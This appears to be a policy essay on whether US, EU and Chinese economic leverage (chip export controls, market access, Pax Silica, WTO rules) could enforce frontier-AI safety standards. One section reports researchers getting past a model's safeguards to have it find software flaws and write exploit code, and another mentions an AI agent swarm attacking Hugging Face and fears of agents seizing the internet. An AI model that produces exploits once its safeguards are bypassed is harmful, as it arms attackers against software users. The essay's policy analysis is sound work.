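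The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it processes. An H200 scores a little under 16,000, so about 760 of them would reach the threshold. Working in 16-bit arithmetic at 40% of full speed, those chips would need roughly a year to perform 10²⁵ calculations, the training-run limit that Al Ramiah and colleagues mention. A Chinese company can therefore still rent enough chips for smaller projects, but it would struggle to train a frontier model at one site below the threshold.

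Congress may go further. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that, as of 4 December, leaders of both chambers had agreed to attach three bills to the annual defence bill, which almost always passes.

- The AI Overwatch Act would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months.
- The Chip Security Act would require a way to track advanced chips sent abroad.
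- The Match Act would restrict sales of more chipmaking equipment, including by foreign companies if their governments did not impose similar controls.

The Dutch government and the European Commission oppose the last of these. ASML would lose sales under a law that neither Dutch nor European legislators had passed.

None of these measures requires China to make its AI safer. An H200 buyer could meet the licensing conditions, but they concern American supply, security and revenue. The remote-access rule depends mainly on where a company is headquartered, so a Chinese developer that passed every test in the Paris Call would still be subject to it. John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House committee on China, welcomed the rule because it would "help protect America's lead in the AI race" (Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026)).

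Some people support the controls for safety reasons. Amodei wants democracies to keep a large lead while they slow down and make their systems safer. This could reduce risk if American developers used the time well, but it sets no standard that Beijing could meet in return for chips.

### Did the controls slow China?

The case that they did rests mainly on computing power. Industry insiders estimate that only about 40% of the advanced chips SMIC makes with its older machines work, compared with the usual 80%, so it needs about twice as many wafers to produce the same number of usable chips. David Dai, an analyst at the broker Bernstein, thinks Chinese manufacturers cannot shrink their circuits any further with the equipment they have.

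Chinese companies would also have had less reason to rent American chips abroad or spend billions on H200s if they had enough good domestic chips. Bhandari (2026) argues in *India Signs the Pax Silica* that shortages have kept Chinese firms busy meeting demand at home when they might otherwise have sold AI systems in countries such as India. China's 15% share of the computing power in the world's largest known AI supercomputers is consistent with this, although American companies have also invested more.

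The opposing case starts with the progress Chinese developers have made despite export controls. American models had a comfortable lead when the US and Chinese governments discussed AI in May 2024, and NDTV reports that DeepSeek and Moonshot have since narrowed the gap, often at a fraction of the cost. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that developers can make up for scarce chips with more efficient algorithms and better use of memory, but accepts that the controls limit Chinese computing power.

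DeepSeek's success is weaker evidence against the export controls than it first appears. The company said it trained V3, the model behind its breakthrough in January 2025, on about 2,000 H800s, chips that Nvidia could legally sell to China until October 2023. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the ban on advanced chips was a bigger problem for the company than a lack of money. Chinese developers might be ahead by now if they could have bought all the chips they wanted. Some of their progress may also have come from training on the output of American models without permission, which US agencies alleged in September and China denied.

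Critics also say the controls pushed China to build its own chip industry. Bernstein estimates that local suppliers' share of chipmaking-tool sales in China rose from under a tenth in 2021 to over a quarter in 2026. By keeping Nvidia out, Washington gives Huawei a protected market in which to improve its products. A ban on servicing existing ASML machines might help Chinese engineers copy them, because a local company could hire ASML's Chinese staff and take the machines apart.

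Supporters of the controls can reply that Beijing wanted self-sufficiency long before 2022. Its "Made in China 2025" plan dates from 2015, and its reluctance to allow H200 imports suggests it would protect Huawei even if Washington lifted every restriction. Chinese factories were also still buying as many foreign machines as they could. China's share of ASML's equipment sales rose from about 15% in 2022 to 40% in 2024, probably partly because Chinese customers expected tighter rules.

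Export controls have probably both restricted Chinese computing power and encouraged China to build its own chip supply chain. The evidence for the restriction is fairly good, and the controls gave Chinese companies a stronger reason to buy local tools. Nobody has measured either effect well enough to say how many months the controls have set China back, or how much sooner it will have a full supply chain of its own. Smuggling and rental weaken the restriction on computing power but do little to stop the growth of domestic supply, because Beijing has a reason to invest in domestic chips even while Chinese companies can still get American ones.

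### The order against two Anthropic models

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using its newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the order as the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it turned off both models for everyone.

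The US imposed export controls on Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models in response to a security problem. The two models were essentially the same, but Fable 5 was on general sale and had stronger safeguards. Researchers at Amazon bypassed these safeguards and used the model to look for software flaws and write code that exploited them. Anthropic replied that most of its other models could have produced the same results, according to ITPro's *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic’s Fable and Mythos models*.

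The company then blocked most uses of the workaround, which meant also refusing some harmless requests. It also agreed to give the government earlier access to models that could affect national security and to share information about misuse. The Commerce Department let some trusted partners use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models four days later (Geo News' *Anthropic confirms US lifts export controls on advanced AI models* (2026)).

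This came closer than the chip controls to enforcing a safety standard. The government had a specific complaint that the company could address, and the restriction ended after 18 days. But developers had no published standard beforehand for what would lead to a ban, and the order applied to only one company. The administration was also in a legal dispute with Anthropic over the government's use of its models, which makes its motives harder to judge. Foreign customers lost access through no fault of their own and could do nothing to get it back.

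Allies worried more about the American response than about the models themselves. President Macron welcomed American recognition that frontier AI could be dangerous but called the response "strictly nationalist", according to an Associated Press report carried by KSAT. He urged Trump not to keep the best AI for Americans and promised French developers more money in case cooperation broke down. CEPA, a Washington think tank, describes European fears that the United States had a "kill switch" for technology Europe relied on. Two weeks after the order, American officials assured India it would keep its access to advanced AI (OECD's *US Assures India of Continued Access to Advanced AI Technologies* (2026)).

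The order lasted less than three weeks, but it gave governments that had treated American models as an ordinary commercial service a reason to pay for an alternative. It may therefore have weakened American leverage a little.

### What members want from Pax Silica

Pax Silica is meant to give countries a reason to stay with American technology. Seven governments signed its declaration in December 2025, and 25 participants had signed by August 2026, according to ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026). The founders included Japan and South Korea, both important to the chip supply chain, and the Netherlands and the European Union joined later.

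Pax Silica's members want different things from it. India hopes for dependable access to American chips, which the AI Diffusion Rule would have restricted. Bhandari expects India to keep some distance anyway, and advises Washington to promise not to withdraw the technology arbitrarily. The European Commission wants secure supplies and new business for European companies, and describes membership as part of its effort to become less dependent on others (European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026)). The Philippines is counting on a proposed industrial park for AI supply chains.

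Pax Silica's members had received little by the summer of 2026. Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* supports the initiative but finds few tangible results, and warns that it will fail to keep China out of partners' supply chains if those partners see no clear benefit. Membership does not guarantee access to chips. Singapore, a founding member, was one of ten countries that signed a further declaration in San Francisco on 15 November. The next day the US government filed the remote-access rule, which also requires licences for advanced chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil because of the risk of diversion. Companies headquartered in the United States can qualify for an exemption.

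At present, the main condition for members is to help keep technology away from rivals. They do not have to test frontier models or report incidents. The San Francisco text, reproduced in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026), calls for protecting sensitive technologies and infrastructure from hostile actors. It also mentions technologies whose misuse could threaten security and proposes a working group on "SI security and resilience", so members could add safety standards later.

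### Europe's market and American pressure on digital rules

The European Union has only one developer near the frontier, Mistral, but it has about 450 million consumers whom foreign companies want to reach. Companies often follow EU rules worldwide because one version of a product is cheaper than two, a pattern the legal scholar Anu Bradford calls the Brussels effect. This could work well for safety tests, since a developer that tests a model for Europe has also tested it for everyone else. It works less well for rules about how people use a model, because a company can easily apply those only in Europe.

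The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to test for serious risks, reduce them and report serious incidents. These duties began in August 2025, and a year later the European Commission gained the power to fine companies up to 3% of their worldwide turnover for breaking them. In 2026 the EU agreed to delay the rules on high-risk uses of AI, such as software that screens job applicants, by 16 months, but it did not delay the duties on frontier developers. Tanner and colleagues note that the act's transparency rules also took effect on schedule that August.

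The EU's law sets a safety standard that companies can meet, states in advance what they must do, and applies the same rules to Mistral as to OpenAI or DeepSeek. But the EU would find it painful to carry out its threat against a leading American model that European businesses depend on. Developers can also put pressure on the EU by withholding products, as Meta did with some models in 2024, when it complained that European regulation was unpredictable.

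The United States has used trade pressure to oppose foreign taxes and regulations on its technology companies. In June 2025 Trump broke off trade talks with Canada over its tax on large technology companies, and Canada dropped the tax within days. That August he threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries whose digital taxes or regulations he thought discriminated against American companies. In December the US Trade Representative threatened to restrict European service companies over EU digital rules and named Mistral as a possible target.

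Washington also encourages lighter AI rules without making threats. The 35 governments that signed its AI statement in June 2026 said they aimed to "champion a pro-growth regulatory environment" (Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*). While foreigners were still barred from Fable 5, Jacob Helberg, the American official who leads Pax Silica, said governments should focus more on AI's opportunities than on restricting it (The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint*, 2026).

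It is hard to tell how much American pressure contributed to the EU's delay. Dozens of European companies, including Mistral and ASML, had also asked for a pause, and the technical standards that businesses needed in order to comply were late. The Canadian case is much clearer, because the concession came so soon after the threat. A government can easily satisfy a demand to repeal a rule, but such pressure makes it harder for other countries to set safety standards that American companies dislike.

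### China's counter-leverage

China's strongest source of leverage is its control over rare earths and other minerals that foreign companies need for electronics and weapons. In December 2024, it banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, a move widely seen as retaliation for new chip controls. It restricted exports of seven rare earths in April 2025, after Trump announced tariffs on most of the world, and added more in October. Trump and Xi Jinping reached a truce in South Korea later that month, and China suspended many of its restrictions.

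Xi used rare earths to make Trump retreat from tariffs of more than 100% and to stop a proposed American rule that would have put many more Chinese companies under sanctions. The conditions favoured him, since the United States had few other suppliers and could get relief by giving up specific trade measures.

Xi's success was limited because Washington kept its controls on the best chips and tightened its rules on chip rental in November 2026. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures the next day (Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026)). But a week later it extended its suspension of the 2024 mineral ban until 27 January 2027, according to VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026). The trade truce expires on 10 January. China could apply more pressure quickly because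 it still requires export licences for these minerals and prohibits sales to the US military.

The Chinese demands were about trade, but they affect what the two countries can agree on about safety. Jiang Tianjiao, a researcher at Fudan University in Shanghai, said in a syndicated report carried by NDTV that if Washington wants cooperation on AI, China would like it to remove export controls and other "containment measures". Washington may therefore have to give up some leverage to discuss the risks at all.

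Chinese models also weaken American leverage. DeepSeek and other companies let anyone download some of their models, so a foreign business that loses access to an American model can switch to a cheaper Chinese one. The business still needs chips to run it, and most of the best chips are American. Huawei is trying to supply chips too, and its bid to build AI data centres for the Egyptian government prompted American officials to look for a counteroffer.

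These downloads give Beijing less influence than its minerals do, because users can keep running the copies they have whatever China decides. Beijing could still withhold newer models or online services. In October 2026 it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including a ban on offering foreigners large models trained on what it classes as "core data" (Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026)). If China began to restrict its best models, countries that had adopted them to avoid depending on Washington would have to worry about Beijing as well.

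## When should economic leverage back norms on frontier AI?

Neither Washington nor Beijing has made much use of its economic leverage to promote AI safety. Among those who want governments to do so, some would use it now to back principles that companies and governments have already signed, while others would use it to obtain a new agreement. Anthropic's chief executive wants to use it mainly to hold China back while American developers slow down. Some people think economic pressure would do more harm than good at this stage.

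### Attaching conditions to an agreed standard

President Macron made the simplest proposal in a video message to the Bridgetown summit in November 2026, when he said that agreeing to the Paris Call's principles should be a condition of access to markets, as dpa-AFX reported. A company that refused would lose its customers in every country that adopted the condition. Countries could start adopting it without the consent of Washington or Beijing, and few leading developers would want to give up the European market.

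The main objection is that signing commits a company to very little. The Paris Call lets developers support outside evaluation "where appropriate", so a regulator could check that a company had signed but would struggle to show that it had broken its commitment. Macron's supporters could answer that the EU's AI Act already contains enforceable duties to test models and report incidents, and that other countries could copy them. Those duties would be a better condition than signing the Paris Call, but would be more likely to provoke the kind of American trade threat that made Canada drop its digital tax.

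A more elaborate plan comes from Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*. It has four steps.

1. Governments agree on minimum safety standards for civilian AI.
2. A new International AI Organization checks whether each country's regulator applies these standards, and certifies the countries that pass. It does not certify companies.
3. Certified countries ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries. They can also refuse to sell chips to those countries.
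4. After a transition period, a country may have to enforce these restrictions itself in order to keep its certificate.

Governments would usually rather leave punishment to others, so under the fourth step, a government that kept trading with an uncertified country would lose its own certificate. Countries with frontier developers could protect their companies' secrets, because their own regulators would carry out the inspections. Poorer countries could ask the new organization to monitor companies for them.

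The import ban would be hard to apply. A customs officer cannot tell whether an engineer used an uncertified model to design a car. Many American products also use Chinese models. *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle* (MacCarthy, 2026) mentions Airbnb, DoorDash and the coding tool Cursor as examples. If China had no certificate, other countries would in principle have to shut out American products built with Chinese models.

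Trager and colleagues would introduce the scheme only when governments broadly agree on minimum standards. They accept that a small group of countries may have to start it, though those countries would then bear most of the cost. The negotiators of the Montreal Protocol solved that problem by having the treaty take effect only after enough countries had ratified it.

### Using pressure to obtain an agreement

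In *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026), the philosopher Simon Goldstein and the legal scholar Peter Salib argue that leverage should come before agreement. They argue that China will never accept a slowdown that leaves it permanently in second place, so the United States should be prepared to threaten to throttle China's AI development, and drop the threat in return for a slowdown that binds both countries. The most obvious way to throttle China's development is to restrict its access to chips.

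A draft treaty from the governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would limit the size of training runs and stop research leading towards superintelligence. Members would track AI chips and check what their owners used them for. The coalition could also control the supply of chips to stop outsiders from building superintelligence. The two leading countries would first reach an agreement between themselves, then use their leverage mostly on everyone else. MIRI's team concedes that the political will for this does not exist yet.

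Goldstein and Salib at least offer a way to create some of that will, but Beijing may not respond as they hope. *The seemingly irrelevant Xi-Trump summit points to an increasingly relevant N-2 problem*, in The Brussels Times, argues that China has good reasons to refuse a slowdown. Chinese models are catching up and China is adding electricity generation much faster than the United States, so it would be agreeing to limit itself just as its advantages were becoming clearer.

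China may also be less eager to race than many Americans assume. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) observes that China is not obviously talking or acting, at least in public, as if it wants to beat the United States to superintelligence. Lawfare points to Beijing's advice to its companies not to buy Nvidia's H200s, since a country that put winning the race first would have taken the better chip. That makes an agreement look more achievable, but it also makes threatening to withhold chips a less promising way to get one, because a government that has already told its companies to do without a chip may not concede much to keep access to it.

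### Keeping a lead

Amodei would use economic leverage to gain time. According to NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*, his September essay urged democracies to keep a lead "as large as possible" by refusing to sell China advanced chips, stopping smuggling and preventing Chinese companies from copying American models. American developers could then slow down without being overtaken. Amodei thinks even an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the danger, if developers spent it making their systems safer. Coordination with authoritarian governments is the last of his three steps, which need not come strictly in order.

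Amodei (2026) then proposed American legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. According to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), government agencies or licensed outsiders would have to test the most advanced models, and the government could block training or deployment if capabilities outpaced safeguards. The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* reports that he also endorsed the three export control bills that Congress may add to the annual defence bill.

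Chinese critics object to the order of these steps. Global Times' *Targeting China's AI* describes the plan as choking off China first to widen the gap, then negotiating a slowdown. That summary is fair, though the newspaper also calls the proposal a cover for American hegemony. The plan lists things China must not have but includes no steps China could take to get them. Beijing can also dismiss Amodei more easily because he runs a company that competes with Chinese developers.

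The United States may not need such a large lead to slow down. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six or seven months behind and would be 13 or 14 months behind if they couldn't follow American developers so closely. They learn from American models, published ideas and proven techniques, so if American companies slowed down, Chinese progress would slow somewhat too. The article concludes that the United States could probably regulate its developers without an agreement with China. The argument depends partly on China being short of chips, so it supports some export controls. But it weakens the claim that only the largest possible lead would make a slowdown safe.

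### Holding back

Other writers would leave economic pressure aside for now. Gewirtz and Sheehan (2026), in *How to Make the U.S.-China AI Race Less Dangerous*, argue that neither the United States nor China is ready to slow down, but they have plenty to discuss. The Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) suggests starting with a way to define urgent safety concerns and share research. Both proposals would give the two governments practice in dealing with each other before either took a large risk. Economic pressure could undermine that cooperation. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* says the technology contest has already held back work on an international safety framework.

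Chatham House makes the narrower criticism that chips alone are a poor bargaining tool. It recommends combining several controls, such as limits on the computing power used for training, restrictions on who may run which queries on a model, and identity checks on cloud customers. Getting around all of them would be much harder than getting around one. But they would work only if allies applied them together, and Chatham House thinks frequent changes in US policy have made that difficult.

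One objection to holding back economic leverage is that there may not be time to wait. In September, Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face might be able to take over the entire internet. Even if that takes several years longer than he feared, talks that developed as slowly as the Cold War hotline did would come too late. The talks are still worth having, because any later agreement would need the definitions they are supposed to produce.

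### When would a threat to cut off chips work?

Imagine the United States and China are each deciding whether to slow down or race. The numbers here are invented, and a higher number is better for the country it applies to.

| | China slows down | China races |
|---|---|---|
| United States slows down | US 7, China 7 | US 1, China 9 |
| United States races | US 9, China 1 | US 4, China 4 |

The United States and China both prefer a mutual slowdown to a race. But if the United States slows down, racing raises China's payoff from 7 to 9, so China gains by breaking the agreement. Suppose that losing American chips would lower China's payoff by 4, and that the United States threatens to cut them off if China races.

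China has to compare two chances. One is the chance of losing the chips if it races, which depends on whether Washington would find out and whether it would act. The other is the chance of losing them even if China slows down, because Washington breaks its promise. The threat works if

cost of losing the chips × (chance of losing them if China races − chance of losing them if it slows down) > gain from racing.

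| Situation | Cost of losing chips | Chance if China races | Chance if China slows | China's payoff from slowing | China's payoff from racing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No threat | 4 | 0% | 0% | 7 | **9** |
| Perfect verification and a trusted promise | 4 | 100% | 0% | **7** | 5 |
| Perfect verification, but a promise China doubts | 4 | 100% | 60% | 4.6 | **5** |
| Trusted promise, but weak verification | 4 | 40% | 0% | 7 | **7.4** |
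| Fairly good verification and promise | 4 | 80% | 20% | **6.2** | 5.8 |
| The same, but with better Chinese chips | 2 | 80% | 20% | 6.6 | **7.4** |

In the third row, Washington is certain to detect and punish cheating, yet China still races because it expects that it would probably lose the chips even if it didn't cheat. The threat therefore depends as much on a promise to keep selling as on the punishment. In the last row, domestic substitutes have halved the harm to China of losing American chips, so a threat that used to work no longer does.

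A reward can make up the difference. If Washington offered China something else worth 2 with the same reliability, giving China an 80% chance of receiving it if it slowed down and a 20% chance if it raced, the payoffs in the last row would become 8.2 for slowing and 7.8 for racing. China would then have 4 at stake again, so it would slow down.

So far the example assumes that the United States keeps the agreement, but it also has a reason to break it. If it raced while China slowed down, China would get only 1. In the fifth row, China would slow down only if it thought the United States was more than 60% likely to do the same. So China needs to be able to check on American developers as well.

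The terms of the slowdown matter too. If it kept China in second place, and so was worth only 4 to Beijing, China would race even in the second row, where the threat is perfectly reliable. This is why Goldstein and Salib insist on a mutual deal. But if ChinaTalk is right that Chinese developers depend on following American ones, China would gain less by racing alone. If that payoff fell from 9 to 8, the threat would work even in the last row.

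Real governments don't know these numbers, and China could retaliate by withholding rare earths, which might make Washington less willing to act. But in the example, with a cost of 4, better verification or a more believable promise would secure an agreement just as effectively as a larger threat.

### Too early or too late

Governments that apply pressure before others accept the demand may end up isolated. In 1993 the Clinton administration told Japan to accept numerical targets for American exports and set a ten-month deadline. After 18 months and threats of tariffs, the administration gave up on the targets. According to The Wire China's *Trump’s Board of Trade Move Signals the U.S. has Given Up* (2026), other Asian countries sided with Japan because they feared being next, and some American industries objected to the tariffs. The United States then negotiated a more conventional trade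 deal, which opened Japanese markets somewhat.

Companies can evade export controls even when the governments imposing them agree on the purpose. During the Cold War, the United States and its allies restricted exports to the Soviet bloc through a body called CoCom. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025) describes how Toshiba of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway broke CoCom's rules by selling the Soviet Union advanced milling machinery, which it used to make quieter submarine propellers. Governments that disagreed about the purpose of an AI chip ban would presumably watch their companies less closely.

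The danger in waiting is that China will need American chips less. Asia Times' *America’s chip export controls are working* (2026) cites January estimates that Huawei would not match the H200 before the end of 2027 and that Chinese production would reach only 1–2% of American output in 2026. Perry World House's *U.S. Semiconductors and China’s AI Military Ambitions* puts the computing power of Huawei's newest chips at less than 1% of what its American competitors produce. China will take longer to develop its own chipmaking machines. Chiu's *Washington’s Overlooked Leverage Over China’s Chip Ambitions* (2026) reports that China's new immersion lithography tools are not ready for production, though American and allied companies are speeding up the tools' development by continuing to service equipment in China.

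Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* estimates how many times as much computing power the United States would have as Chinese companies under two American policies. One lets Chinese companies rent chips through large American cloud providers. The other enforces strict limits on rental and smuggling and stops the licensing of H200s.

| American policy | Gap in 2027 | Gap in 2030 if China's chip industry grows slowly | Gap in 2030 if it grows quickly |
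|---|---|---|---|
| Rental through American companies | 7 times | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict enforcement | 12 times | 17 times | 5 times |

Strict enforcement gives the United States a larger lead but less leverage. If Chinese companies rented much of their computing power from American ones, Washington could threaten to withdraw it. Once it has cut them off, it has much less to threaten them with. ChinaTalk's *BIS (Finally) Takes a Stand* estimates that chips rented abroad supplied two-fifths of China's AI computing power before the November 2026 rule. Washington issued that rule without asking for any safety measure in return.

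People who expect superintelligence soon can reasonably answer that the computing power would help China build dangerous systems while the two sides were still bargaining. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn’t imminent, the Trump administration may be right* cites Jake Sullivan and Tal Feldman's view that many decisions about chip controls depend on how close one thinks superintelligence is. If it may be only months away, denying chips at once makes more sense. If it is ten years away, China will probably have its own chips by then, and Washington would do better to bargain while China still needs American ones.

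As commercial ties grow, some forms of pressure also do more harm to the country applying them. A year ago, American models handled about 70% of the text passing through OpenRouter, a service that connects businesses to many different models. The Brussels Times puts their share at about 30% now, with Chinese models filling much of the cheaper end of the market. OpenRouter's customers are not typical of all businesses, but an import ban on uncertified Chinese models would hurt more American companies today than in 2023, when Trager and colleagues proposed their scheme.

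Governments can reduce the conflict between acting early and acting late by publishing their conditions well before they enforce them, which gives allies time to object and companies time to comply. Congress could set such conditions in the defence bill it is now considering. An outright ban on chip sales would limit the president's ability to negotiate, as the embargo on Cuba did. A clause letting the president resume sales under a verified safety agreement would allow the US to keep offering those sales in return for an agreement.

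### What world trade law allows

The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), which the WTO administers, forbids most bans on imports and exports, and forbids members from treating one member's goods worse than another's. A ban on AI products from uncertified countries, or on selling chips to them, would normally break these rules unless an exception covered it. A separate agreement on services would apply to cloud computing and online access to models. It has similar exceptions, but under it countries only have to open the services they have agreed to open.

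The GATT's *general exceptions* allow measures necessary to protect human life or health, among other aims. A government could plausibly argue that this covers restrictions on untested models that might help someone make a biological weapon. It would have to show that no less restrictive measure would provide the same protection, and that it was not discriminating arbitrarily between countries or using safety as a pretext to protect its own industry.

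The closest precedent is an American law that banned shrimp from countries that the US government had not certified as protecting sea turtles from fishing nets. In 1998 the WTO's Appellate Body accepted the purpose of the law but rejected the way the United States applied it. American officials had negotiated seriously with some countries but not with the Asian countries that complained, and had demanded almost the same rules everywhere. They had even refused shrimp caught by turtle-safe methods if it came from an uncertified country. The United States then made its rules more flexible and tried to negotiate a treaty, and in 2001 the Appellate Body accepted the ban.

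This ruling favours governments that try to agree on a standard before restricting trade. It also suggests a weakness in Trager and colleagues' scheme, which certifies countries rather than companies. A careful developer in an uncertified country would be in much the same position as the fishermen who used turtle-safe nets. Letting such a developer obtain its own certificate would make the scheme easier to defend.

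The *security exception* in WTO rules lets a government do what it considers necessary to protect its essential security interests in certain circumstances, such as when trade supplies a foreign military or during an "emergency in international relations". The United States says each government may judge for itself whether the exception applies, but WTO panels disagree. In 2019, in a dispute between Russia and Ukraine, one panel ruled that panels can check whether an emergency exists, though it left governments considerable freedom in choosing how to respond. In 2022 other panels rejected the American security defence of tariffs on steel and aluminium.

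A ban on selling advanced chips to a military rival fits this exception fairly well. A ban that ended once the rival's companies accepted outside testing would be harder to present as a response to an emergency, and might have to rely on the general exceptions, which have stricter conditions. Trade law therefore makes a chip ban easier to justify when it is meant to weaken a rival than when it is meant to enforce a safety standard.

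In practice, WTO law constrains some countries more than others. The WTO's Appellate Body has lacked enough judges to hear appeals since December 2019, so a government that loses a case can appeal and leave it unresolved. The EU and China have agreed with some other members to use arbitration instead, but the United States has not. China could therefore get a final ruling against a European restriction, but probably not against an American one. The United States would be more likely to answer a European restriction with tariffs than with a legal challenge.

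### Independent evaluation before release

Independent evaluation is one of the more promising standards to back with economic leverage because leading companies support it. Suppose a rule required someone other than the developer to test a frontier model before its release. Washington could press China to accept the rule by withholding chips, and the EU could press American developers by closing its market to models that haven't been independently tested. The table applies the conditions that have helped economic pressure succeed in other fields to the situation in December 2026.

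| Condition | Washington presses China with chips | The EU presses American developers with market access |
|---|---|---|
| Small demand | Mostly met, since China already reviews models before release | Mostly met, since most of the leading developers already accept some outside evaluation |
| Clear demand | Not met | Partly met, through testing duties in the AI Act |
| Dependent target | Met for the best chips | Met, though European businesses also depend on the models |
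| Few alternatives | Mostly met for now, despite smuggling and rental | Mostly met |
| Compliance would end the pressure | Not met | Met |
| Sender keeps the standard itself | Not met in law | Met, since Mistral faces the same rules |
| Agreement among senders | Not met | Partly met |
| Allies in the target country | A few scientists and officials | Company staff and many voters, but not the White House |

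China already has a review procedure it could build on. According to Lawfare, more than 700 generative AI models had completed its filing procedure before deployment by the end of 2025. The procedure mostly controls content, but MacCarthy thinks China could easily adapt it to restrict models for safety reasons. He also argues that the United States has created a de facto licensing system by using export controls to decide who may use which American model. Both governments therefore already accept that the state may examine a model before its public release.

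The two countries have not agreed on what "independent" means, and neither would trust the other's evaluators. A workable definition might require evaluators to be independent of the developer but let each country use its own. Both countries' evaluators would have to run the same tests, and each country would have to be able to check some of the other's results. Amodei's proposal for American law, which would accept either government testers or licensed outsiders, is compatible with such a definition.

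The United States falls short most clearly on the conditions it controls. It has no law requiring American developers to undergo such tests, and it has never offered to sell China more chips if Chinese developers submitted to them. Nobody has written down a demand for such testing, so allies could hardly support one.

Its threat is also less believable than its control over chips would suggest. GZERO Media's *The Trump-Xi summit can't escape the fallout of Nvidia's spygate* describes the November rule as carefully limited to avoid antagonising Beijing before the two presidents met. That month, Nvidia's chief executive resigned over his links with a Singapore firm that the US government was investigating for supplying chips to Chinese customers. The board reinstated him eleven days later, after what it called input from senior levels of the government. ChinaTalk's *Jensen Returns* attributes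 the reversal to a fall in share prices. If investors can change the government's mind that quickly, Beijing has reason to doubt that Washington would keep up a chip ban that cost American companies many billions of dollars.

Leverage over chips has another limitation for this standard. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) points out that chip controls may slow the training of a future model but cannot stop a Chinese laboratory from publishing the weights of one it has already trained.

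The EU meets more of the conditions. Its main difficulty is that the American government could retaliate against a restriction that American companies might otherwise accept. Other signatories of the Paris Call could make retaliation less likely by adopting the same test at the same time, since Washington would find it harder to single out one of them. On present evidence, the EU could therefore soon begin to make market access conditional on this standard, but withholding chips to make China accept it would probably fail until Washington had a clear demand and a believable offer.

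### Designing for a norm with few defenders

Few people in either country would notice if a developer skipped an evaluation, and fewer could make their government act. An agreement therefore has to provide some of the monitoring and pressure that voters, lawyers and exporters provide in other fields.

The agreement would need better verification than a trade treaty, because no foreign exporter would lose business from a violation and complain. Outside evaluators would need continuing access to company records and the right to report a missing test to both governments. In the worked example, these powers make China more likely to lose its chips if it cheats and Washington less likely to cut off the supply over a false rumour.

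Automatic terms would help because governments tend to hesitate when nobody at home is pressing them to act. For example, export licences could be renewed every three months if evaluators confirmed that they had tested every large model released in that time. A missed test would reduce the next shipment by a fixed amount, and completing it would restore that amount. These terms would be meant to keep Nvidia's lobbying or a quarrel over Taiwan from affecting the outcome. A determined president could still ignore the rule, but writing it into law would make interference visible. The two sides would also need a few weeks to dispute a finding, since an automatic penalty for a clerical error could wreck the agreement.

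Inducements might also create some of the missing defenders. A Chinese company that could get more computing power by accepting evaluation would have a reason to ask Beijing to let the evaluators in. The reward is best given in instalments, because governments sometimes stop cooperating once they have what they wanted, as Romania did after joining the Council of Europe. In December 2025 the Carnegie Endowment described a similar approach to H200 sales, in which Washington would limit the number sold and use each shipment as leverage.

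Rented computing power would suit this purpose better than chips, because an American company can cut off a customer's access but cannot take back a chip that is already in China. The November rule does not cover computing power rented inside the United States, so ChinaTalk expects that some of the demand may move from Malaysia to Virginia. Washington could let Chinese companies rent there on condition that their models pass an outside evaluation before release. The best Chinese developers might refuse to train their most valuable models on American computers for fear of spying. Those that accepted would be the first Chinese companies with a financial interest in meeting the evaluation requirement.
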